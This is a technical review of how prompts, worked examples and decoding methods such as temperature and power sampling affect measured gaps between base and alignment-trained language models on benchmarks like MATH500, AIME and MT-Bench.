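Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, yet the usual before-and-after test showed an improvement of more than 20 points. An alignment bonus that came only from familiarity with the chat template could be just as large, and it would hide a real loss of 5 or 10 points. The typical error is probably smaller, because few models react to templates as strongly as this one.

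### Tuning the settings for each model

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend choosing the temperature and top-p separately for each model and then keeping them the same across tests. Top-p, which restricts sampling to the most likely tokens, changed accuracy by up to 8% in their experiments. They followed this advice when they retested dozens of reasoning models, with several runs for each. Of the studies described here, theirs comes closest to giving every model a fair chance, although it concerns reasoning and not preference or safety training.

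Only some of the published gains remained. The three models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B still scored 12 to 15 points higher than it on MATH500. The OpenRS developers, who started from a small model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement. On MATH500, the starting model scored 84.9% and the three OpenRS models scored between 84.1% and 85.1%.

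They also tested base models beside the instruction-trained versions from the same developer, which is closer to the comparison that an alignment tax requires. The results on MATH500, in percent, all show a bonus:

| Model | Base version | Instruction-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.3 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.6 | 77.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 51.7 | 74.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.3 | 82.9 |

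Part of the bonus is real, because Alibaba trained these versions on mathematics and instruction following. But the 3.3% for the smallest general model looks suspicious. The model may be that poor at mathematics, but it would get the same score if it often failed to put its answer where the marking program looks. According to Chandak and colleagues, these tests were zero-shot. The search for good settings covered temperature and top-p, which affect every model, but left out worked examples, which often help base models most. Giving each model its own best temperature can therefore still leave the base model much further below its best possible score than the aligned model.

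The direction of the result also changed from test to test. On AIME'24, the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 20.7% and the instruction-trained version 15.7%, which would be a tax of 5 points. The test has 30 problems, so the difference is one and a half problems, and each average varied by about 4 points between runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the choice of computer alone could change a model's score on this test by as much as 8%. A 5-point tax on this test would therefore mean very little even if both models had received the same effort.

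## Does prompt search help base models more than aligned ones?

Prompt search usually helps base models more than aligned ones, and most of the extra gain comes from the first few worked examples. The evidence for this is fairly good when the measure is how well a model acts as an assistant, but much more limited for capabilities such as mathematics.

A base model has to infer from the prompt what kind of text it is continuing, so a good prompt can help it a lot. Alignment training already teaches a model to answer questions, so the same prompt helps an aligned model less. The base model's score should therefore vary more from prompt to prompt, and searching for a better prompt should raise it more.

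A prompt search that writes detailed instructions, such as a request to check each step, could instead help the aligned model more, because it can act on instructions that a base model might treat as just more text. On TruthfulQA, for instance, InstructGPT was far more sensitive than GPT-3 to the choice of prompt.

### URIAL, a fixed prompt with three examples

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested how well a base model could act as an assistant when given a single handwritten prompt. Their prompt, URIAL, describes a helpful and honest assistant and then gives three example questions with answers, about 1,000 tokens in all. The answers imitate ChatGPT's style by first engaging with the question, often listing numbered points, and ending with a short summary.

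GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the models' answers to 1,000 requests from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. Llama 2 70B averaged 3.33 with a plain template and 4.74 with URIAL, slightly above its aligned version's 4.67. Mistral 7B with URIAL also beat its aligned version, by 4.63 to 4.44, while Llama 2 7B with URIAL scored slightly lower than its aligned version, by 4.33 to 4.47. Mistral scored almost the same with a different set of three examples, so its result didn't depend on a lucky choice.

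However, the elicitation effort was uneven. Lin and colleagues designed URIAL for base models after studying what alignment training changes, but gave the aligned models only the system prompts their developers recommended. URIAL's examples also display the depth and engaging tone the judges scored.

To see what alignment training changes, Lin and colleagues had the aligned version of Llama 2 7B answer each request, always choosing its most probable token. At every position, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, then checked how highly it ranked the aligned model's next token. It ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The remaining tokens often expressed style or caution, such as "However" and "sorry", and the models differed most near the start of an answer. Lin and colleagues concluded that alignment training mainly teaches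 style and that the knowledge comes from pretraining.

These percentages probably make the two models look more alike than they are. The base model was always continuing text that the aligned model had written, so its own mistakes could not affect later tokens. A few tokens can also decide an answer, since an early "sorry" usually leads to a refusal. In an answer of 300 tokens, 7.8% is about 23 tokens that the base model ranked fourth or lower. The comparison does help explain why prompts work so well on base models, because if the models differ most at the start, a prompt that gets the start right should remove much of the difference.

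### More examples, and a search for better ones

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, compared nine base models using URIAL with their aligned versions on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups. GPT-4 marks the answers out of 10. The aligned version had the higher average in all nine pairs, by 0.1 to 2.5 points. On the opening questions alone, without the follow-ups, the base model scored higher in two pairs, Llama 2 70B and the original Mistral 7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. The base version of GPT-4 averaged 6.50 with URIAL, against 8.99 for the aligned version.

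The gap between the aligned and base versions doesn't follow one pattern across subjects. The aligned version of Llama 3.1 8B led by 3.3 points in mathematics and 0.8 in the humanities, while the aligned version of GPT-4 led by 0.8 in mathematics and 4.0 in the humanities. Each subject has only ten questions, so some of this variation is noise.

Part of the base models' deficit came from URIAL itself. Its example conversations all stop after one answer, and the base models did especially badly on follow-up questions. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two exchanges, Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, compared with 7.73 for the aligned version.

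Zhao and colleagues then added randomly chosen examples from SkillMix, a dataset of high-quality answers. Scores on the first question rose with the first 10 to 30 examples and then levelled off. They also searched for the best examples to add to URIAL's three. They tried 100 SkillMix examples as the fourth, kept the best, and looked for a fifth and sixth among the stronger candidates. Llama 3.1 8B's score on the first question rose from 6.95 to 7.61 with one added example and to 7.81 with three. The three examples together closed about two-thirds of the gap to the aligned version, which scored 8.27.

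That probably overstates the search's benefit, because the search chose the examples using the MT-Bench questions themselves, although with a different judge. Zhao and colleagues checked the result on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a model's answers beat GPT-4 Turbo's on 805 other requests. The three added examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's win rate from 7.3% to only 8.2%, while with ten random SkillMix examples it was about 15%. The search seems to have found examples that suited MT-Bench more than they helped in general.

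They also gave URIAL to an aligned model, the instruction-trained version of Mistral 7B v0.2, and its score fell. These are the scores on the first question:

| Prompts | Base | Aligned | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples for either model | 6.52 | 7.92 | 1.40 |
| URIAL for both | 6.99 | 7.58 | 0.59 |
| URIAL for the base model only | 6.99 | 7.92 | 0.93 |
| URIAL plus one searched example for the base model only | 7.52 | 7.92 | 0.40 |

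Using URIAL for both models understates the bonus, because the prompt lowers the aligned model's score. When each model gets the better of the two simple options, the bonus is 0.93. Prompt search for the base model cuts it to 0.40, but nobody ran an equal search for the aligned model. Adding more examples from SkillMix slightly lowered the aligned model's score. In one variant, the prompt contained the example questions without their answers, and the aligned model sometimes answered all of them, which lowered its score to 4.29.

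### The same help for both models

In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Task-Agnostic Prefix Prompt for Instruction Following*, Ye, Hwang and colleagues (2023) put the same eight worked examples, taken from other kinds of task, before every question in 119 tasks. Scores rose by an average of 34.6% for base models and 12.3% for instruction-trained ones. Ye and colleagues marked the models' answers against reference answers, which gives more direct evidence of capability than a judge's ratings do.

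The true difference in relative gains may be larger, because the averages leave out two families of instruction-trained models, OPT-IML and FLAN-T5, whose performance the examples harmed in preliminary tests. But the same absolute gain is a larger percentage for a model that starts from a lower score. In the same experiment, the base version of GPT-3 with the examples outscored an early instruction-trained version without them.

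The closest thing to an equal search on both models comes from Singla, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization Enables Tuning-free Self-Alignment of Language Models*. Their method first has GPT-4 Turbo improve the answers in 16 worked examples, which every model shares. It then writes a system prompt for each model separately:

1. The search starts from a basic prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant."
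2. The model answers a sample request, with the two most relevant worked examples in its prompt.
3. GPT-4 Turbo chooses suitable criteria, scores the answer and rewrites the system prompt to fix its weaknesses.
4. The search keeps the two best prompts and writes three new versions of each, for 20 rounds.

That makes 120 prompts per model. Singla and colleagues ran the search on three base models and their aligned versions, then had GPT-4 Turbo score the answers to new requests from 1 to 5:

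| Model | Base, basic prompt | Base, after search | Aligned, basic prompt | Aligned, after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.10 | 4.06 | 3.66 | 4.06 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.02 | 4.23 | 4.07 | 4.36 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.83 | 3.88 | 4.07 | 4.40 |

The base models gained about 2 points and the aligned models 0.3 to 0.4. The aligned models had less room to improve on a scale that stops at 5, but this explains only part of the difference, since the base models covered 65–74% of the distance to a perfect score and the aligned models 30–35%.

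Singla and colleagues report that base models can outperform their aligned versions. In the table, this happens only for Mistral and Llama 2, and only when the base model uses a prompt found by the search while the aligned model keeps the basic prompt. When both models use prompts found by the search, the aligned model ties with the base model in one pair and scores higher in the other two.

The 120 system prompts contributed very little of the gain. With the worked examples and a basic system prompt, the base version of Mistral already scored 4.04, compared with a final score of 4.06, and Llama 2 70B scored 4.17, compared with 4.23. The finding is therefore mostly about worked examples. It agrees with Bai and colleagues' few-shot tests, in which examples removed the large aligned models' lead.

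The experiment also gives some evidence that base models respond to detailed instructions. Without any examples, the optimized system prompt raised the score of the base Llama 2 70B from 2.02 to 3.63, while the aligned Mistral's score rose only from 3.66 to 3.67. But instructions seem to add little once a base model has good examples. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that URIAL's written rules made no significant difference.

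The scores measure how good an answer is as an assistant's reply, so none of these results measure an alignment tax on capability. The same model, GPT-4 Turbo, guided the search and judged the result.

### Step-by-step reasoning on one side only

The most useful figures for mathematics come from *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which tested two of Google's PaLM 2 models on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. One was a base model and the other, text-bison, had instruction training.

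| Prompt added to the question | PaLM 2-L (base) | text-bison (instruction-trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.0 | 56.8 |
| "Let's think step by step." | 71.8 | 64.4 |
| Best prompt from an automatic search | 80.2 | 68.5 |

The base and instruction-trained models are not versions of the same model, so the differences between the columns can't be used to estimate the alignment tax. The gains within each column are still informative. Asking for step-by-step reasoning added 37.8 points to the base model's score and 7.6 to the instruction-trained model's, perhaps because the instruction-trained model often wrote out its steps without being asked.

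Text-bison leads by 30.4 points if it alone gets the five-word instruction, while the base model leads by 15.0 if only the base model gets it. A tester comparing a real pair could make an error of similar size without noticing. Leaving the instruction out for both models also biases the comparison, because it mainly lowers the base model's score.

Without any examples of reasoning, the best instruction from the search gave the base model roughly the same accuracy as a prompt with worked solutions. Yang and colleagues placed the instruction at the start of the base model's answer, so the model was continuing a solution that had already begun. For text-bison, they placed it before or after the question.

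The base model was also much more sensitive to wording. It scored 60.5% with "Let's solve the problem together." and 49.4% with "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step." Yang and colleagues tried the same four simple prompts on both models, including an empty prompt, and the standard deviation of the scores was about 16 points for the base model and 4 for text-bison. Four prompts are too few for a precise estimate, but a difference like this makes the expected best score rise faster for a base model as more prompts are tried.

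Newer aligned models may gain even less, at least on questions that need little reasoning. Faghih and colleagues added a chain-of-thought prompt for 21 models on TruthfulQA, and average accuracy rose from 44.4% to 45.1%. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, so we can't infer from it how much the prompt would help in mathematics.

### Automatic optimizers and their budgets

Yang and colleagues found their best prompts with an optimizer called OPRO. At each step, a language model reads the 20 best prompts so far with their scores, along with three sample questions, and writes eight new prompts. OPRO tests these on about 260 training questions and adds them, with their scores, to the earlier prompts. The default of 200 steps allows up to 1,600 prompts.

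Trying far fewer prompts may be enough. In the main run on the base model, accuracy on the training questions rose from 60.5% to 78.2% by step 6, after at most 48 prompts, and reached 80.2% at step 107. About 90% of the improvement came from roughly the first twentieth of the prompts. The published accuracies on the test questions are slightly too high, because Yang and colleagues chose each model's best prompt by its test score.

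Later optimizers choose their trials more carefully. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPRO, the predecessor of the widely used MIPROv2. A language model first proposes instructions that suit the data. MIPRO then combines them with candidate worked examples, tests the combinations on small batches of questions, and fits a statistical model to the results to predict which combinations are worth trying next.

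*GEPA* (2025) describes an optimizer that learns from written feedback as well as scores. It runs the model on a few tasks and records the reasoning and any tool use. A language model then reads the record, diagnoses what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. GEPA tests the new prompt and keeps a set of the best prompts, including ones that do well on different tasks, so that later prompts can combine their lessons. It outperformed MIPROv2 by more than 10% and beat a reinforcement-learning method that used 24,000 attempts.

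No published study appears to have run MIPROv2 or GEPA on both a base model and its aligned version. Studies of chat models show only what the aligned model might gain, which varies widely by task. When Faghih and colleagues applied both optimizers to five models, average accuracy rose from 49.0% to 56.7% on TruthfulQA but fell from 92.2% to 89.6% on GSM8K. A tester should therefore keep the original prompt among the candidates and check the winning prompt on separate questions before using it.

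*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (2025) found average gains of only about 1% for DeepSeek V3, a very large chat model. The optimization mostly replaced words with synonyms or made small clarifications. The paper suggests that large models react less to wording because their alignment is more refined, but it didn't test the base version, so size alone could also explain the result.

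For a base model, the choice of optimizer probably matters more than the number of trials. An optimizer that only rewrites instructions would leave out worked examples, which produced most of the gain in Singla and colleagues' experiment. MIPRO searches for both instructions and examples, so it looks like the safer choice for comparing a base model with its aligned version. The first good examples would probably shrink the alignment bonus considerably, but it's much less clear whether further search would turn it into an alignment tax.

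Testers would also have to run the search separately on each model. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) tried about 100 prompts per model on a grammar-correction task. The best prompt for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B raised its score from 50.74 to 52.28. The best prompt for Google's Gemini made Qwen3-8B miss most of the errors, which lowered its score to 23.64. Transfer did less harm in Singla and colleagues' experiment, where the base version of Llama 2 70B scored 4.19 with the prompt optimized for Mistral and 4.23 with its own. But a tester who optimized a prompt on the aligned model and reused it for the base model couldn't know in advance which of these results to expect.

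## Can decoding settings close or create the gap?

Decoding settings can close most of a measured gap between a base model and an aligned one, or create a gap. Decoding is the step that turns a model's probabilities into text. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, tested the base and instruction-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500. The instruction-trained version led by 34 points with ordinary sampling, 12 at a low temperature and 6 with a more elaborate way of finding likely answers.

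### How temperature acts on each model

Before each token, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. If z_v is the logit of token v, the probability of sampling v at temperature T is

p_T(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens u. This is the same as raising each of the model's ordinary probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1. Temperature 1 leaves the probabilities alone and lower temperatures favour the likeliest tokens. At temperature 0 the tester always takes the likeliest token, a method called greedy decoding.

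Alignment training tends to concentrate probability on fewer tokens, so the same temperature leaves less randomness in the aligned model's answers. Suppose that training multiplies every logit by 2.5 and changes nothing else. The aligned model at temperature T then behaves exactly like the base model at temperature T/2.5. Suppose also that an answer depends on ten choices. At each one, the base model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the likeliest token leads to the right answer. The chance of a correct answer, in percent, is then:

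| Shared temperature | Base model | Aligned model | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 17.8 | 17.2 |
| 0.5 | 8.6 | 73.4 | 64.8 |
| 0.2 | 73.4 | 99.8 | 26.4 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The two models rank the tokens identically, so the training added no mathematical skill. But a tester who used the same decoding settings for both could report a gain of anywhere from 0 to 65 points. Real effects should be smaller, because real training also changes the ranking and most tokens in an answer matter much less than these ten.

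Temperature has no effect on some tests. It divides every logit by the same positive number, which doesn't change their order. If a tester marks a multiple-choice question by checking which option has the highest probability, accuracy is therefore the same at every temperature. Temperature can affect accuracy when the model writes out its answer by sampling.

*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) extends the evidence beyond models trained to reason. The paper measures the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible ways to continue a text, and finds it significantly lower in aligned models than in base models. On the science and mathematics questions in MMLU, changing the decoding settings typically moved aligned models' accuracy by less than 10%, but moved base models' accuracy by up to 31%. A badly chosen temperature will therefore usually lower the base model's accuracy more, which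 inflates an alignment bonus or hides an alignment tax.

### Calibration after preference training

Researchers noticed this concentration early on, while studying calibration. If a model is well calibrated, then about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70%, for example, are correct. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. In a quick additional experiment, versions of the same base models that had gone through Bai and colleagues' training to be helpful and harmless looked very badly calibrated. Raising the temperature to a single value, 2.5, largely fixed the problem on three different evaluations.

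The factor of 2.5 in the example above comes from this result. On those questions, preference training acted much like multiplying the logits by 2.5. If the same were true of longer answers, a tester who sampled from both models at temperature 1 would sample from the aligned model about as narrowly as from the base model at 0.4. That is a considerable extrapolation, because the experiment measured calibration on short answers, not the accuracy of written solutions. Kadavath and colleagues also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that changing the temperature could not repair.

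Later work suggests that a single temperature is often not enough to undo the damage that reinforcement learning from human feedback does to calibration. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) observe that this damage varies, so their method predicts a separate temperature for each token. It improved calibration by 10–50% over earlier methods on three language tests. If a single temperature had undone the effect of training, there would have been much less left to improve.

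Some information that alignment training obscures is also easier to recover by asking the model than by changing a decoding setting. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) reports that training on human feedback generally worsened the calibration of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's probabilities. For ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2, the confidence the models stated in words, once adjusted with temperature scaling, was generally better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with less than half the calibration error. The aligned models evidently still had useful information about their uncertainty, even where their token probabilities had become a poor guide to it.

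Other tendencies persist at any temperature because they are too strong for flattening the probabilities to remove. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), models still produced confident phrases more often than hedged ones at the maximum temperature, and a publicly available reward model scored hedged answers well below plain ones. Testers therefore can't turn an aligned model back into its base model by changing the temperature, and have to search for a good temperature for each model separately, as Hochlehnert and colleagues did.

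### Pooling samples from many temperatures

Testing a model at its best single temperature can still miss some of what it can do. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, sampled answers at temperatures from 0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.1, with 1,024 answers per problem at each temperature above 0. They counted a problem as solved if any answer was right. Qwen3-4B solved 60.0% of the 30 problems in AIME 2025 at temperature 0.6, and 73.3% when they pooled the answers from all temperatures. Pooling added an average of 7.3 points across four Qwen3 models and five tests.

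Pooling uses about twelve times as many answers, so Wu and colleagues tested whether the extra attempts explain the gain by drawing 13,312 answers per problem from Qwen3-4B at a single temperature. Some of the later answers were correct, but GPT-5 checked their reasoning and judged them to be lucky guesses, so no additional problem counted as solved after the first 1,024 answers. Spreading the answers over many temperatures instead added 6.7 points, or two problems.

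This is a good control, but it covers one model on 30 problems. The evidence that particular problems need particular temperatures is weaker. On one problem, the model succeeded twice in 1,024 attempts at temperature 0.7 and never at 0.9. If its true success rate had been 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, it would still have had about a 13% chance of failing every attempt at 0.9.

Wu and colleagues then compared Qwen3-4B with Polaris-4B-Preview, which other researchers had trained from it using reinforcement learning for reasoning. When they sampled at one temperature, Qwen3-4B came closer to Polaris as the number of samples grew but never caught up. When they pooled samples from temperatures between 0 and 1.4, each model solved 27 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, though the two sets of solved problems differed slightly.

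Neither model is a base model. Alibaba had already post-trained Qwen3-4B, and Wu and colleagues ran it in thinking mode, so the comparison covers only the further reasoning training that produced Polaris. The effort was also unequal, because Polaris ran only at temperature 1.4, which its developers had suggested, while Qwen3-4B got 128 samples at each of several temperatures. If the temperatures were again 0.1 apart, Qwen3-4B got about 1,800 samples per problem and Polaris got 128. Polaris might have solved more problems with samples from several temperatures. The result shows that Qwen3-4B could solve as many problems as Polaris when given many samples, but Polaris kept a clear lead when each model had one attempt.

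Qwen3-4B's one-attempt score, measured as average accuracy over 1,024 answers, was nearly identical across the temperatures on all five tests. This fits the finding that post-trained models are fairly insensitive to decoding settings. Temperature did make a difference on problems the model solved very rarely, but a user could benefit only by recognising a correct answer among hundreds of wrong ones.

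### Power sampling

Lowering the temperature sharpens the probabilities one token at a time. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed sharpening the probabilities of whole answers instead. If p(x) is the probability that the base model writes the complete answer x, power sampling aims to produce it with probability

p(x)^α / Σ_x′ p(x′)^α,

where α is greater than 1 and the sum runs over all possible answers. Setting the temperature to 1/α sounds equivalent, but it gives a different result.

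A small example, adapted from Karan and Du, shows why. Suppose a model writes two tokens, each either a or b. The probabilities of the four possible sequences are 0 for aa, 0.44 for ab, 0.28 for ba and 0.28 for bb. With a power of 2, the two methods give these weights to the first token:

| First token | Ordinary probability | Weight in power sampling | Weight at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
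| a | 0.44 | 0.44² = 0.194 | 0.44² = 0.194 |
| b | 0.56 | 0.28² + 0.28² = 0.157 | (0.28 + 0.28)² = 0.314 |

Power sampling chooses token a 55% of the time because a leads to the most likely complete sequence, whereas low-temperature sampling chooses token b 62% of the time because b is the more likely token on its own, even though its probability is then split between two continuations.

The two methods are closely related, however. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, proved that the power-sampling weight of a token is its low-temperature weight multiplied by a factor for what follows:

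weight(v) = p(v)^α × Σ_c p(c | v)^α,

where c runs over all the ways to continue after v. In the example, the factor is 1 for a, which has only one possible continuation, and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 for b. Low temperature leaves this factor out.

The difference between low-temperature sampling and power sampling could matter in mathematics if a shortcut is the more likely first step but leads to scattered answers. In an invented example from Ji and colleagues, a model starts by guessing 60% of the time and by planning 40% of the time. It answers correctly 55% of the time after a guess and 95% of the time after a plan, so ordinary sampling gives the right answer 71% of the time. At temperature 0.25, the model guesses even more often, and accuracy rises only to 74%. Power sampling with a power of 4 raises it to 86%, mainly because planning followed by the right answer is the most likely sequence.

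Nobody can add up the probabilities of every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the power distribution with a standard statistical method, Metropolis–Hastings sampling:

1. The base model writes a block of 192 tokens at temperature 0.25.
2. The sampler picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
3. The sampler accepts the new version x′ in place of the current version x with probability min{1, [p(x′)^α q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α q(x′ | x)]}, where q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current version is x. The sum over all possible answers cancels, so there is no need to calculate it.
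4. After ten attempted rewrites, the model adds another block, and the process repeats until the answer ends.

The method needs no training, no answer key and no second model. Karan and Du used a power of 4 and compared the results with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent:

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
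| Base model, temperature 1 | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Base model, temperature 0.25 | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Base model, power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| After reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

On MATH500, power sampling closes 87% of the gap between the base model and the trained one, but lowering the temperature alone closes two-thirds of it without extra compute. Much of the apparent benefit of reinforcement learning in this table therefore comes from sampling the base model at temperature 1, a poor setting for it.

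Power sampling also gives the base model more elicitation effort than the trained model received. It generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for an answer of average length on MATH500, and Karan and Du report no power-sampling scores for the trained models. Its lead on programming is easier to explain, since the reinforcement learning covered only mathematics.

Their results also include an exception to the rule that aligned models are insensitive to temperature. Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, a small instruction-trained model, rose from 21.3% to 58.5% on HumanEval when the temperature fell from 1 to 0.25, so a tester can't assume that every reasonable setting will work well for the aligned model.

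Low temperature can reduce a trained model's score. Ji and colleagues tested DeepSeek-Math-7B and a version trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. On MATH500, lowering the temperature to 0.25 barely changed the starting model's score (36.2% to 36.6%) but reduced the trained model's score from 49.2% to 41.2%, so the apparent gain from training shrank from 13.0 points to 4.6. On GPQA, both models scored 33.3% with ordinary sampling. At the low temperature, the starting model scored 43.0% and the trained model 30.3%, so training would appear to have lowered the score by 12.7 points.

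Chance probably explains part of that loss, because the test has only 198 questions and the starting model's 43.0% is well above its score with any other method. Even so, comparing the two models only at temperature 0.25 would have led someone to conclude that the training did serious damage, even though a comparison at temperature 1 would have found none.

### Faster samplers and simple selection

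Later versions of power sampling are much faster. Ji and colleagues estimate the missing factor by having the model write several short continuations of each promising token, which at best took about a tenth of the time. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) rewrite mainly where the model is uncertain about the next token. Their method ran up to 12.6 times as fast as the original and scored 75.8% on MATH500, 62.2% on HumanEval and 42.4% on GPQA with Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

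A much simpler method, taking the most common answer from 16 attempts, did better still on one test, MATH500. Ji and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 78.9% this way, slightly above the 78.5% of the model trained with reinforcement learning. For DeepSeek-Math-7B, the method raised the starting model's score by 10 points and left the trained model's score unchanged.

In October 2026, Talwar and colleagues questioned whether these samplers work for the reason their inventors gave. They argue that with realistic amounts of computation, the samplers don't come close to the power distribution and instead search for text to which the model assigns high probability. Power-SMC, for example, writes many partial answers in parallel and regularly replaces the weaker ones with copies of the stronger ones. In one run with 64 partial answers, all the final answers grew from just six different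 beginnings.

To test this explanation, they replaced the statistical machinery with plain selection. One method generates several answers at low temperature and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token. Another writes 16 answers in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four likeliest and copies them. Neither method uses the correct answers. Talwar and colleagues ran everything on both versions of Qwen2.5-7B, which gives a rare comparison of a base and an aligned model with the same decoding methods applied to each. These are their MATH500 scores:

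| Decoding method | Base | Instruction-trained | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0 | 73.1 | 34.1 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 63.1 | 75.4 | 12.3 |
| Likeliest complete answer | 67.2 | 77.0 | 9.8 |
| Repeated selection of likely beginnings | 70.0 | 76.9 | 6.9 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 76.9 | 6.3 |

Simple selection largely reproduces the gains from Power-SMC, as Talwar and colleagues say. Which explanation is right matters little for the size of the bonus. The base model could score about 70% without further training, more than 30 points above its score with ordinary sampling. The instruction-trained model gained less than 4 points from the same methods. The low-temperature bonus of 12.3 points is close to the 12.5 points calculated from Hochlehnert and colleagues' separate measurements of the same two models.

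The remaining 6 points do not isolate the effect of alignment training, because Alibaba's instruction training included mathematics and better prompts might raise the base model's score further. On GPQA, the bonus fell from 7.3 points with ordinary sampling to between 2.9 and 4.3 with the methods in the table that select likely answers, but these differences are imprecise because there were so few questions.

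Talwar and colleagues also trained models to match the power distribution more closely, to test whether this would improve results. The instruction-trained Qwen model improved to 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA, its best results, but the base model collapsed into answers that were far too short. Each added token multiplies an answer's probability by a number no greater than 1, so short answers tend to have higher total probability. The cruder samplers had avoided this problem only because they never came close to matching the power distribution. Selecting answers by total probability could therefore penalise whichever model needs to write more.

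### The opening word and a few borrowed tokens

The other reply of October 2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), used harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they had trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. Their main test was 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, on which training had raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. They allowed every method up to 8,192 tokens per answer.

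Power sampling brought no consistent improvement on AIME. The table gives the accuracy of two base models and their trained versions, in percent:

| Model and test | Base, greedy | Base, temperature 0.6 | Base, power sampling | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
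| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 23.3 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

The greedy scores are rough because they come from a single run on 30 problems, but power sampling did not clearly beat them in any case. Long answers seem to cause problems for the sampler. The share of the smaller model's answers that ended without a result rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%.

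In Zhang and colleagues' study, power sampling raised three base models' scores on MATH-500 by 2 to 4 points. That was 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning, compared with 87% in Karan and Du's earlier results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The studies used different models and different baselines. Zhang and colleagues measured improvement over sampling at temperature 0.6 with unlikely tokens excluded, while Karan and Du measured it from temperature 1. Some of the difference in the share recovered is therefore probably the benefit of a lower temperature, which the later study's baseline already included.

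Zhang and colleagues then examined the generated text to explain the rest of the gain. The trained model began its answers with "Alright", while the base model's openings varied widely. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright", with no other change, raised its AIME accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%, an increase equal to 35% of the gain from training.

This figure is less reliable than it looks. Starting the response with "Alright, I" raised accuracy to only 11.6%, and the base model's own score ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3% in repeated runs. The base model also received its questions in a chat format and often began by continuing the template instead of solving the problem. Adding "Alright, I" may have helped partly by getting the model past a format it had not learned to handle. Worked examples might have done the same, but the experiment did not include them.

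To find out where the remaining gain came from, Zhang and colleagues ran both models on the same text as it was generated. They used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, and sampled from the base model everywhere else. About 4% of tokens came from the trained model, and accuracy rose to 18.4%, which recovers 90.5% of the gain (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%). Results were similar for three pairs of models on MATH-500.

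The borrowed tokens affected far more than their own positions, because the base model continued from each one. Answers grew from about 3,200 tokens to 6,200, nearly as long as the trained model's. When Zhang and colleagues kept the same opening word but used the base model's own most likely token at the points of disagreement, accuracy reached only 14.7%. So the choice of token mattered, not just the removal of randomness.

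Simple rules could not imitate these choices. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at predetermined types of places cut accuracy to 4.5%. In a sample of correct answers to problems the base model had always failed, about three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording.

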